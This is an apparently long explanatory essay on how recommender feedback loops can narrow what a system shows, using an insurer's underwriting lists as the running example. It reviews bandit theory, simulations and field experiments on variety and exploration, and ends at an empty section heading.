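A system can stop showing class C even without such a rule. Suppose it always shows the class with the higher average value, its estimate for class A is fixed at the correct value of 0.15, and it has shown class C 20 times. If class C has no wins, the system never shows it again, as in the earlier example of ranking by average. If class C has one win, its average is 4/20, or 0.20, so the system shows it next. But seven more losses would lower that average to 4/27, or 0.148, and the system would show only class A from then on. Including the cases where later losses push class C's average below 0.15, the system permanently stops showing class C about 42% of the time.

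*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. It studies customers who read all the earlier reviews of two products and then buy whichever looks better, which is how a system without exploration behaves. The better product can lose if all its early reviews are bad, but the chance of that shrinks very quickly as reviews accumulate. It can also lose if its early reviews have a slightly worse average. When the two products are close in quality, this second risk falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of early reviews, so a trial with four times as many reviews may only halve it. A longer trial can help more when the options are as far apart as A and C.

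### Why the error lasts

Early good luck corrects itself. If class A won 8 of its first 20 showings, the system would show it more often and its average would fall back towards 0.15. But if class C won none, the system would stop showing it and would get no new evidence about it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and never sits on a cold one either. They show that repeating what has worked creates a bias against risky and new options, and class C is both. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but the learner also persists longer with options that are poor.

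Most ranking systems move an option down the list instead of removing it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to this case, in which a learner takes smaller samples of options it rates as inferior. If a system underrates class C and shows it once a week instead of ten times, evidence of the mistake arrives ten times more slowly.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show that a system without exploration can get stuck exactly when there is a "decoy", a false account of the rewards that is correct about the option being shown but wrongly makes that option the best. If class A is really worth 0.15 and class C 0.32, a decoy would have class A at 0.15 and class C at 0.05. While the system shows only class A, both accounts fit its data equally well.

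A decoy cannot exist if the system has other knowledge that rules it out. For example, if the insurer knew that at least one of its lines was worth 0.30, learning that class A was worth 0.15 would be enough to keep the system searching. Slivkins and colleagues find that such knowledge is uncommon in the standard problems without context. Their proof guarantees only that the system has some chance of getting stuck, and that chance may be very small.

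The effect can also occur without software. In the model in *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024), employers who have bad early experiences with a group of workers hire fewer of them and so keep their mistaken views, while employers with good experiences hire more and correct their mistaken views. An experiment with an artificial labour market supported the model's main predictions. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage) reports the same pattern in the records of a large US retailer. Managers whose early experiences with Black workers were negative later hired substantially fewer of them, and the decline persisted.

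This is some of the closest evidence for professional recommenders, because hiring managers also choose for an organisation. A recruiting system trained on their decisions could learn the same bias. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) shows how such a bias could spread between firms. In its model, firms share data on past hires, and a group can suffer "perpetual underestimation" if there is too little data on it, even though no employer is prejudiced.

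### Interests that change with exposure

The calculations for class C treat underwriters' interests as fixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets interests change and separates two effects. It defines a filter bubble as the system's selection of limited content, and an echo chamber as the strengthening or weakening of a person's interest through repeated exposure.

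They give the person an interest score μ for each option and measure how far all the scores together have moved from their starting values:

distance = √(sum over options of (μ now − μ at the start)²)

Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later falls back, and strongly degenerate if it eventually stays above any given limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that weak degeneracy needs only mild conditions on an option that the system keeps showing. Roughly, high interest must always have some chance of rising further, and low interest some chance of falling further. Strong degeneracy also requires that changes in interest be limited in size and, on average, push it towards the extremes.

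In the simulation, a person's interest in an option rises by a small step each time they click on it and falls by the same step each time they see it and don't click. Suppose the step is 0.01 and the person starts with a 73% chance of clicking. Clicks outnumber non-clicks, so interest tends to rise, and after 200 showings the chance of a click is roughly 91%. An option that starts at 27% falls to about 9% after the same number of showings.

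Jiang and colleagues compared five systems, each showing 5 of 100 options at a time for 5,000 rounds. Interests changed fastest when the system was given the options the person would come to like most quickly, and second fastest when it was given the person's exact current interests. Thompson sampling, an upper-confidence-bound method and random selection followed, in that order. Under all but random selection, the options shown and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five, although exploration slowed the narrowing.

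They then added new options over time. The table shows whether interests kept moving away from their starting point over 10,000 rounds:

| System | Fixed pool of 100 | Pool grows to 600 | Pool grows to about 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of the two with perfect information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Upper confidence bound | Yes | Almost stops | No |
| Random | Yes, slowly | No | No |

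In the middle column, the pool gains options at a falling rate, and in the last, it gains five every round. If the pool grows too slowly, the system has to show some options repeatedly, but if it grows in proportion to the number of showings, the system can limit how often it shows each one. The upper-confidence-bound method does well because it shows every new option before returning to old ones.

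People's interests also vary from day to day. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) proves that this variation doesn't break the loop if it averages zero and the system settles on the same options. In the example with a 73% chance of a click, random swings of up to 3 points in the interest score would lower the average chance to 65%. Clicks would still outnumber ignored showings, so interest would still rise, but about a third more slowly.

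Resets do limit the loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich suppose that on each round there is a probability q that the person's interest returns to its starting level, or part of the way there. Their limit on the average rise in interest is:

average step × (1 / ((1 − s)q) − 1)

Here s is the share of current interest that survives a reset. If the average step is 0.005, the chance of a reset is 1% and no interest survives a reset, interest rises by at most about 0.5 on average, however long the loop runs. That would raise a 73% chance of a click to about 82%. In simulations, the loop appeared under all four methods the researchers tried with noise, including random selection, and resets limited it under each. The researchers did not estimate how often real people's interests reset.

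### Drift in matrix factorisation

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that Jiang and colleagues treat each option as unrelated to the others. Real recommenders use a click on one option to predict clicks on similar ones. Matrix factorisation, a common way to do this, describes each option by a short list of features and each person by a matching list of weights. As in LinUCB, the weighted features add up to a score, which the method converts into a predicted chance of a click.

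Kalimeris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, prove that the person's weights grow at every update under three conditions:

- The options vary in every independent direction that the features can describe.
- The weights don't all start at zero.
- People shift towards what they already like and away from what they don't, so they react a little more strongly than the system predicts.

Suppose a single feature is +1 for familiar business and −1 for unfamiliar business, and the system gives it a weight of 0.5 for one underwriter. The system then predicts a 62% chance of a click on a familiar file and 38% on an unfamiliar one. If the underwriter is moderately sensitive, the true chances in the model are 79% and 21%. The familiar file gets more clicks than predicted and the unfamiliar file gets fewer, and both errors lead the system to raise the weight.

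The theorem doesn't establish how fast this happens, and Kalimeris and colleagues leave that question open. They also assume in their model that people with firm opinions hardly shift. In the example, the push at a weight of 2 is only about 3% of the push at 0.5, so growth continues but becomes very slow. In simulations using film and song ratings, recommendations concentrated on options that matched the user's initial tastes, and did so faster when the system favoured high scores more strongly.

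Facebook also tested a remedy on users who had been seeing many videos with borderline nudity. Showing them less of this material for three weeks raised their likes, comments and other interactions by up to 2%, in a comparison with 37,000 users in each group. This suggests that the system had been showing them too much of it, but it isn't evidence that their tastes had changed, because they may never have wanted so much.

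### Whether underwriters' interests grow

Nobody seems to have measured whether underwriters become more interested in a kind of business by seeing more of it. Some increase is plausible, since the twentieth cyber file is easier to quote than the first. But interest seems unlikely to grow without limit, because underwriters open files to do a job, and a team that has filled its warehouse quota has a reason to stop opening warehouse files.

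Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, offer a model that may suit professionals better. A reader's opinion runs from −1 to +1, and each news article pushes it towards one end, but part of the reader's original view always remains. The opinion therefore moves only a limited distance:

final opinion = (α × original opinion ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

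α is the pull of the original view, γ is the pull of new articles, and ε is the share of articles from the side that has earned fewer clicks. The sign depends on which side the system comes to favour.

An underwriter might be choosing between familiar business (+1) and a new line (−1), with a mild original preference of +0.3. If α is 0.2, γ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the preference ends up at +0.5 if the system favours familiar business and at −0.1 if it favours the new line. Early clicks can decide which happens. An underwriter who starts at +0.6 always ends up favouring familiar business, at +0.7. So early luck could mean that even a professional with stable views seldom sees a new line, though their preferences would change only moderately.

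An underwriter may also start afresh after changing teams or when managers change the insurer's appetite. But if the system keeps the old click records, they will still influence what it recommends.

Differences in early luck could at least send underwriters towards different lines and keep the team's business varied. A shared system may reduce this variety. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that the loop made individual shoppers' purchases more varied but reduced variety across all shoppers, because demand became concentrated on a few popular items.

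### Whether new applications protect variety

Underwriters receive plenty of new applications. If each one counts as an option, the pool grows as fast as in the best case Jiang and colleagues tested.

The steady flow of new applications keeps individual files from reappearing but doesn't protect class C, because the system learns about kinds of application. Jiang and colleagues apply their results to categories as well as single items. A new warehouse application adds one more showing to a category the system already has data on. An insurer may receive 50,000 applications a year and add only one new line of business, so the pool of categories hardly grows.

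Variety in the applications and the people handling them could help in another way. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) proves that a system choosing between two options can learn well without deliberate exploration if situations vary enough, a condition called covariate diversity. Whatever the system's current estimates, each option must look best in a varied set of situations. For example, the system might rate class C below class A for most of the team but above it for the specialist. It would then keep showing class C to the specialist and learning from the results.

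The condition fails if an option can look worse in every situation. That could happen to class C if the model gives each class a base score that applies in every situation and an early run of losses sharply lowers class C's base score. The guarantee also covers only two options. With more than two, the system succeeds only with some probability.

Slivkins and colleagues find that a system that doesn't explore seems to succeed only when situations vary and a fairly simple formula links them to rewards. If the only assumption is that similar situations have similar rewards, the system can get stuck in almost all cases. An insurer usually won't know in advance which case applies to its business.

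Tests on real data are more encouraging. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 public datasets in which the method without exploration beat a wide range of bandit methods on more than 400. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that this method also gets some "free" exploration when there are many options and little time, because it switches to other options after disappointing results. But both findings concern total reward. A system with many good options can lose several of them and still earn nearly the maximum, so a high total reward doesn't show that the system has kept its range of options.

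### What brokers send

Brokers also respond to how the insurer treats their applications. If class C files get no reply, a broker has little reason to send more. Suppose brokers send 20 a month and cut the number by 10% each month that they hear nothing. After a year they would be sending about 6 a month. The system would then have fewer class C files to show even if it started exploring.

Good evidence shows that brokers and agents move business for reasons of this kind, but not that a ranking system has caused them to. Risk & Insurance's *Re-Keying And Workflow Friction Are Costing Carriers Placement, Ivans Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 700 US agents surveyed by Ivans, an insurance software company, said they had reduced business with an insurer because its process was too difficult. Among specialists in commercial insurance, about a tenth of the sample, 43% had done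 so in the past month after the process broke down before a quote. These agents approach an average of five insurers for each mid-sized risk, so they can fairly easily replace one that doesn't answer.

Brokers may also stop sending their best files. First Connect's *The growth lever carriers have been overlooking*, which is sponsored material, describes well-matched agents who go through the quoting process, get declined and "just stop trying", leaving applications that no other insurer wanted. First Connect sells a marketplace that matches agents with insurers, so it has an interest in this claim. If the claim is right, class C's results would get worse after the system stopped showing that class, and any later trial would seem to confirm the decision to stop showing it.

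*The Quick No*, from another vendor, Kalepa, describes the opposite response, in which a broker who gets a slow, unexplained refusal doesn't know what was wrong and sends a similar application next time. Both accounts could be true. A broker with other insurers available might leave, while one who still hopes for a quote might keep sending unsuitable files. An explanation would help in either case, but underwriters may not have time to give one. Canadian Underwriter's *How underwriters can expedite the submission process for brokers* (2023) cites a survey by the software company Send in which 71% of underwriters said they lacked time to tell brokers what business they wanted.

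### Skills that fade

Underwriters may also get worse at business they rarely see, though this is a hypothesis without direct evidence from underwriting. A team that quotes two class C files a year might take longer over each one, ask brokers the wrong questions and set poorer prices. Written guidelines or a specialist who keeps working on the line could prevent some of this.

If the hypothesis is right, class C's actual value would fall. Suppose the chance of a win after a click fell from 0.40 to 0.15 because the team was out of practice. Class C's value per showing would fall from 0.32 to 0.12, below class A's 0.15. Ranking class C lower would then be correct, even though the system's earlier mistake had caused the decline.

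## How much narrowing has been measured

The mechanisms described so far could narrow a list drastically or hardly at all. Researchers have looked for narrowing in an online shop, on streaming services and in simulations, and their results conflict, partly because they measured different things. A group's choices can become less varied overall even as each member's choices become more varied.

### Four measures of variety

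The simplest measure is the number of distinct options, or kinds of option, that the system shows. A list that covered twelve lines of business in January and eight in June has narrowed. But this count treats a line shown once the same as a line shown a thousand times, so researchers usually add a measure of concentration. The most common is the Gini coefficient:

Gini = sum of the differences between every pair of options / (number of options × total showings)

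Suppose a system shows four classes a total of 100 times, split 70, 20, 10 and 0. The differences between the six pairs are 50, 60, 70, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 220. Dividing by 400 (four classes times 100 showings) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.55. An even split gives 0. If one class gets all 100 showings, the coefficient is 0.75, the maximum for four options. The maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of options grows. A related measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares. It is 0.25 for the even split and 0.54 for the 70, 20, 10 and 0 split.

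The third measure is variety per person, and the fourth is similarity between people. Similarity is often calculated as the number of options both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give an example with four users and four items that shows how these measures can diverge. In underwriting terms, four underwriters might each open ten files from a line of their own. A recommender then persuades all four to open five warehouse files and five contractor files instead:

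| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines opened by the team | 4 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient across the four lines | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lines opened per underwriter | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity between any two underwriters | 0 | 1 |

Each underwriter now sees more variety, but the insurer has lost two lines of business. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argued that recommenders can increase variety for each person while reducing it overall, because they push each person to new products but often push everyone to the same ones.

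### Experiments with shoppers and listeners

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer in August 2013, with 1.1 million visitors and 82,290 products. Most visitors saw no recommendations. Two smaller groups saw a panel of products that other people had viewed or bought along with the one on screen.

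Both panels made the group's purchases more concentrated, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. It raised the share of the best-selling subcategory from 2.2% to 5.6% and the share of the top five from 10.0% to 14.5%. The variety of each shopper's own purchases didn't clearly change, but this was hard to measure because most buyers bought only one item. Shoppers combined subcategories more often. Each of the top five subcategories shared buyers with 52 others on average, compared with 36 without recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people explored more but that similar people explored the same things.

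Niche products lost market share but still sold more than before, because the panels raised sales overall. An insurer couldn't count on the same increase, because its underwriting team has a fixed number of hours. A line that loses share of the list will probably get fewer quotes.

Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern at Spotify. Their experiment covered 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, one group saw ten podcasts chosen to match their taste in music, and the other saw the ten most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. Personalised recommendations raised the number of podcasts played by 29%. Among people who played any, each person's podcasts were 11.5% less varied in category with personalised recommendations, and what they played differed 6% more from person to person.

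The fall in variety per person may partly reflect a change in who was listening, because personalisation also attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing. But Holtz and colleagues estimated a fall even among those who would have listened anyway. Variety was also about 3% lower in listening that started elsewhere in the app, where the two groups saw the same thing, which suggests that the recommendations affected what people looked for by themselves.

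The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The retailer compared recommendations with none at all, while Spotify compared personalised recommendations with a list of popular podcasts. Everyone given the popular list sees the same few podcasts, so almost any personalised list would make listeners differ more. Holtz and colleagues also measured categories of podcast, whereas earlier work had usually measured sales of individual products.

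Neither experiment tests the feedback loop well. Spotify did not update its recommendations during the two weeks. The retailer updated its recommendations every three days, but over three quarters of visitors saw none, so most of the new data came from people the system had not influenced.

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, followed listeners for longer but without an experiment. They mapped songs so that those often sharing a playlist were close together, then measured how widely each person's listening was spread across the map. For the great majority of listeners, the songs Spotify chose were closer together than the songs they chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 had also shifted away from algorithmic recommendations.

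Anderson and colleagues note that these are correlations. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search on their own when they want something different. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of music streaming, reports that recommendations by algorithms and by human editors can affect variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of user.

### Newer systems that spread attention more widely

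A much larger experiment at Netflix found that better recommendations reduced concentration. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups drawn from 8.56 million subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released over the next 60 days.

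The improvements lowered the concentration of Netflix's recommendations, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, by 5.7%, but lowered the concentration of plays by only 1.2%. Attention shifted away from the most-played 5% of titles, mainly to titles in the upper half of the popularity ranking but below that top group. The number of different titles per person rose by 1.2%, and viewing time also rose, by 0.37%.

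Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it can't predict well what a person would like. A better algorithm needs fewer viewings to predict who would enjoy a moderately popular title, so it suggests hits less often. Titles in the bottom half of the ranking hardly gained, because they had too few viewings even for the better algorithm. An insurer's new line, like class C, would also have too little data.

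The authors all worked at Netflix, but the experiment was large and randomized, so the result is hard to dismiss. Its main limitation is that it only compares a newer recommender with a slightly older one. It shows that the newer one concentrates viewing less, but not how either compares with having no recommender, or what either does over several years.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewers' choices to estimate the effects of replacing the platform's recommender with simpler methods. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and add very little variety. Ranking by popularity would cut engagement by 12% and matrix factorisation by 4%, and both would greatly reduce variety. Studies of older methods may therefore overstate the narrowing that a large modern platform causes, but they may still be a fair guide for an insurer with too little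 data for more advanced methods.

Spotify has also reported gains from a podcast recommender built on a language model, which it tested with millions of users, according to Salvador (2026) in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*. Listening outside people's habits rose by as much as 5.4%, and discoveries of new shows by as much as 14.3%. Spotify designed the system to balance established tastes against the listener's current situation, so the result shows what a platform can achieve when it aims for discovery.

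One experiment found that a live system was showing people too little of something they liked. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a higher ranking to videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%.

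The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it had no data to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the system kept recommending related videos. The same problem affects class C after a run of bad luck. The experiment doesn't measure how common such mistakes are, but it is good evidence that they can persist on a platform with plenty of data.

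### Simulations of the whole loop

A feedback loop may take years to narrow a list. Field experiments usually last a few weeks, but simulations can cover the longer period. In an often-cited 2018 paper, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated a recommender that learned from choices it had influenced. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loop in this simulation made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them.

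In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started their simulations from real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and, separately, 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. Each simulation covered two years, with monthly retraining. They tested eight recommendation algorithms and varied the adoption rate, the share of choices that people made from the recommended list, from 0% to 100%.

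At the end of the two years, music listeners who followed more recommendations had more varied histories than those who followed fewer. The same was true of shoppers under some algorithms, though the effect was weaker. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulation from month to month, variety per person fell in all of them. Invented numbers show how both can be true. A higher Gini coefficient means less variety:

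| Adoption rate | Gini per person, first month | Gini per person, last month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Variety falls along both rows, although comparing them in the last month suggests that recommendations add variety. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that this gain is illusory and that the loop steadily narrows what each person consumes.

The second half of that conclusion seems too strong. Variety fell at every adoption rate, including 0%, where nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused the fall there. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices. Simulated people who choose for themselves pick from a set made up of 40% currently popular items, 40% their own past favourites and only 20% unfamiliar items, so past choices shape later ones even without recommendations. Comparing variety across adoption rates at the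 same date would better isolate the effect of recommendations, but Barlacchi and colleagues warn against that comparison.

Their measure of variety per person, the Gini coefficient, includes only items that the person has already chosen, so someone who buys nothing but coffee scores 0, the same as someone who buys a hundred different things once each. The score can also rise when habits stay the same. If a shopper buys coffee every month and batteries twice a year, the score is 0 after a month with one purchase of each, but 0.36 after a full year with 12 purchases of coffee and 2 of batteries.

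The results for the whole group are more convincing because they varied with the adoption rate. Among Amazon shoppers, following recommendations generally concentrated demand. Under the algorithm with the strongest effect, the group's Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Three of the eight algorithms more than doubled the similarity between shoppers. In the music data, the same algorithms changed the group's concentration little and raised the similarity between listeners by 15% at most.

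### Restaurants that lose their visitors

Weng and colleagues' own simulation isolates the effect of retraining more cleanly. It uses phone location records from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, with 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each area. The simulated residents keep their real daily schedules, but a recommender suggests where to go on each trip for food. It offers up to 20 places within a realistic distance, excluding any that have already reached their customer limit for the week. Every week for about three years, the system retrains on the previous four months of visits. In a control version, it trains only once.

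The researchers counted the restaurants and other food venues that residents had visited at the start but that no simulated resident had visited in the past three months. By the last half-year, the results with retraining were:

| What the system recommends | Venues without visits, range across the four areas |
|---|---|
| Places the resident already visits most | 46–55% |
| Places with the same visitors as the resident's usual ones | 21–41% |
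| Places that similar residents visit | 62–71% |
| Places where people usually go next from that kind of location | 45–57% |

With retraining, at least a fifth of venues lost all their simulated visitors under every method. Without it, the share was 5–30%. Weng and colleagues attribute 55–75% of the loss to retraining, which they calculate as the difference between the two shares divided by the share with retraining. For example, if 60% of venues lost all their visitors with retraining and 20% did without it, retraining would account for two thirds of the loss.

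The methods reached similar totals in different ways. The first sends people back to their own favourites, which narrows each person's choices. The last two send different people to the same places, which made residents' visits 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar as in the real records. Losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that already had few visits, because a venue with few recorded visits can easily go four months without a visitor and drop out of the training data.

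A venue "without visits" had lost every simulated resident, but it could still have other customers and would not necessarily close. The simulation left other people's real visits unchanged, and there were between about 66,000 and 291,000 of them in each area.

### What the simulated people are like

The amount of narrowing in a simulation depends heavily on its rule for how people choose. In Weng and colleagues' main results, residents follow the recommendations on every food trip, so a restaurant that drops out of the training data stays out because nobody walks in by chance. Real people do walk in by chance, and underwriters also find files in the inbox, so a line of business that has dropped out of the data can return. The researchers also tried adoption rates of 25% to 75% in Boston and found that the algorithms ranked in the same order on income segregation, the study's other main outcome.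 That result doesn't show how many restaurants would disappear at those rates.

Simulations also differ in how they treat changes in taste. In Jiang and colleagues' model, described earlier, each click makes a person keener on an option. Salvador reports on a model by the economist Samsun Knight in which people come to enjoy something as they get to know it, then tire of it. A system that pursues immediate clicks may then drop unfamiliar material too early and keep showing old favourites for too long. In Knight's simulations, a moderate amount of prediction error sometimes left people better off because the mistakes brought variety. Neither rule fits underwriting well, because an underwriter who is bored with warehouse files still has to open them.

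Recommendations can have erratic results even when people's tastes don't change. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) simulated 4,000 people with fixed preferences among 200 items. The system recommended items to each person one at a time, without repeats. When it always recommended its best guess, the same item became very popular in some runs and unpopular in others. An insurer's experience with its own system is like a single run. If class C disappears from one insurer's list, it might have become popular at another insurer with the same software and the same applications.

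### Underwriters, lenders and recruiters

All of these measurements come from consumers or simulations of consumers. Weng and colleagues note that nearly all earlier evidence on feedback loops concerns online items such as songs, films and products. The size of the effect on people who choose for an organisation, as in underwriting, lending, sales or hiring, is therefore unknown.

Narrowing at an insurer could be larger than on consumer platforms, because an insurer has less data to correct early mistakes and may have only a few people working on each line of business. It could also be smaller, because managers set targets for the portfolio and underwriters have other ways to find business. The Netflix result doesn't transfer easily, because it depended on algorithms trained on large amounts of viewing data.

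An insurer could measure part of the effect from its own records. Suppose class C makes up a steady 10% of applications received throughout the year, and an underwriter's list has 200 places a month. If class C falls from 16 of those places (8%) in January to 4 (2%) in December, the drop is larger than chance would normally explain. Comparing the list with applications received matters because brokers may also have changed what they send.

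To find out whether retraining caused the fall, the insurer could keep a copy of January's system and have it rank December's applications without showing anyone the result. If the old copy gives class C 15 places and the current system gives it 4, retraining accounts for the difference. This is the same comparison as Weng and colleagues' control, and it is easy to run because no underwriter has to work from the old list. It would miss any effect of the loop on brokers or on underwriters' skills. It also couldn't show whether the system was right to drop class C, because that depends on what the unlisted applications would have been worth.

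## Keeping untried options in view

An insurer can learn the value of unlisted applications only by listing some of them, which means giving up something now for a possible benefit later. The closest evidence on professional decisions comes from recruiting.

### A test on one company's hiring records

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) examines how a Fortune 500 company chose applicants to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, using 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about 90% of interviews still didn't lead to a hire. Interviews take skilled staff away from other work, so the study judged each selection method by its hire rate, the share of chosen applicants whom the company would hire after an interview.

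The journal article compares two algorithms with the recruiters. An earlier working paper by Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021), under the same title, also includes a third, simpler one:

- The **fixed model** learns from the 2016–17 interviews which applicants the company tends to hire, and then never changes.
- The **updated model** starts out the same but keeps retraining on the results of the applicants it selects.
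- The **exploration-bonus model** also retrains, but it adds a bonus to an applicant's predicted chance of a hire if the applicant is unlike those in its data. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, like LinUCB.

Nobody knows whether the company would have hired people it never interviewed. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways, the first of which was to look only at applicants who were interviewed. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters' choices and compared its top quarter of applicants with that of the exploration-bonus model. The company hired 20% of the applicants who were only in the exploration-bonus model's top quarter, and 6% of those who were only in the imitation model's.

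They then estimated hire rates for everyone the algorithms would have chosen, using inverse propensity weighting. This works only if recruiters didn't base their choices on anything missing from the data. That is plausible here because the recruiters never met applicants and saw little beyond the same standard form.

The third approach used differences in strictness among recruiters, to whom the company assigned applicants at random. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, the strict ones should have picked better applicants, but they didn't. Li and colleagues also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high bonus-model scores and 6.3% of those with low scores. That gap is consistent with the other results, but it is smaller than its margin of error.

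The weighted estimates from the two versions are:

| Who selects | Hire rate (2021) | Black or Hispanic share (2021) | Hire rate (2025) | Black or Hispanic share (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Fixed model | 24% | 2% | – | – |
| Updated model | 35% | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Exploration-bonus model | 33% | 24% | 27% | 24% |

Based on the 2025 figures, making 100 hires would take about 1,000 interviews if recruiters chose the candidates, 310 if the updated model did, and 370 if the bonus model did. Most of the improvement over the recruiters therefore came from better prediction, and exploration slightly reduced it. But exploration greatly changed who got an interview. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of all applicants. Their share of the updated model's selections was far below that, while their share of the bonus model's selections was far above it.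 Both models also chose more women than the recruiters did.

The study doesn't show that the gains from exploration outweigh its losses. Neither model's choices visibly improved over the 16-month test, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 gain from updating. By the end, the two models' hire rates were about equal, but the estimates are noisy. The evidence that exploration helps a firm learn faster comes from simulations. In one, Li and colleagues gradually raised the hire rate of Black applicants to 100%. The bonus model detected the change much sooner than the updated model did, though few real changes are that large.

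Li and colleagues point out other limits. No algorithm chose any real applicants, and the models could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. If the bonus model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got results for only those five. A hire also reflects what managers wanted, including any bias, and there were too few job ratings to train a model on performance. If every firm explored this way, they would compete for the same overlooked applicants, so each would gain less.

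### Whether exploration pays later

Large platforms have better evidence on later benefits, although only for consumers. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments at Google on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary A/B test can't measure how exploration changes the supply of videos, because both groups of users draw on the same collection. If one group gives a new video its first thousand likes, the recommender can show it to the other group too.

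Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. A group might contain 5% of users and 5% of videos, and its users could see only those videos. In one group, the system reserved some places for new and rarely watched videos. Once a video had enough positive responses, it had to compete with everything else without those reserved places. The researchers counted only what happened after that point.

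Over three months, the group with reserved places had about 50% more videos that went on to succeed. The increase was 48% for videos with over 10,000 positive responses and 54% for those with over 10 million, so it wasn't limited to minor successes.

A larger supply of successful videos is useful only if viewers benefit. To test whether they do, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the number of successful videos removed. They infer that adding videos would help, though they warn that the benefit may level off. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because removing videos people already like isn't the same as adding ones they have never seen.

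Another of their experiments is more relevant to an insurer because it isolates what the system learns. They trained one copy of the ranking model on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations and another on data from users who hadn't. Both copies then made recommendations without exploring. Users were more satisfied with recommendations from the copy trained on the exploratory data, and its lead kept growing for three months.

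Pinterest has measured the benefit over a longer period (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *PinEqualizer*). It limited one group of users to content that existed when the test began. A second group also saw newer content, but Pinterest removed an equal amount at random so that both groups had the same amount to choose from. Exploration reduced engagement at first, but users became more likely to return, which eventually outweighed the loss. Some of that benefit may come from people liking new pictures, and a new line of insurance doesn't have that appeal.

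Both companies have also found that giving every new item the same trial is wasteful. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, explain that some items would succeed without a trial, some would fail regardless, and some need slightly more exposure than an equal share. Their system at Google predicts how much exposure each item needs. It still gives unpromising items some exposure in case the prediction is wrong. Pinterest ends a trial once an item has succeeded or once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low.

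Gudmundsson and colleagues also reduced the need for trials by hiding items' past response rates at random during training, which made their model rely less on past popularity and more on what each item contained. An insurer could do the same by sometimes hiding a class's past win rate, so that its model learned more from the details of each building or business.

### When the reward needs several steps

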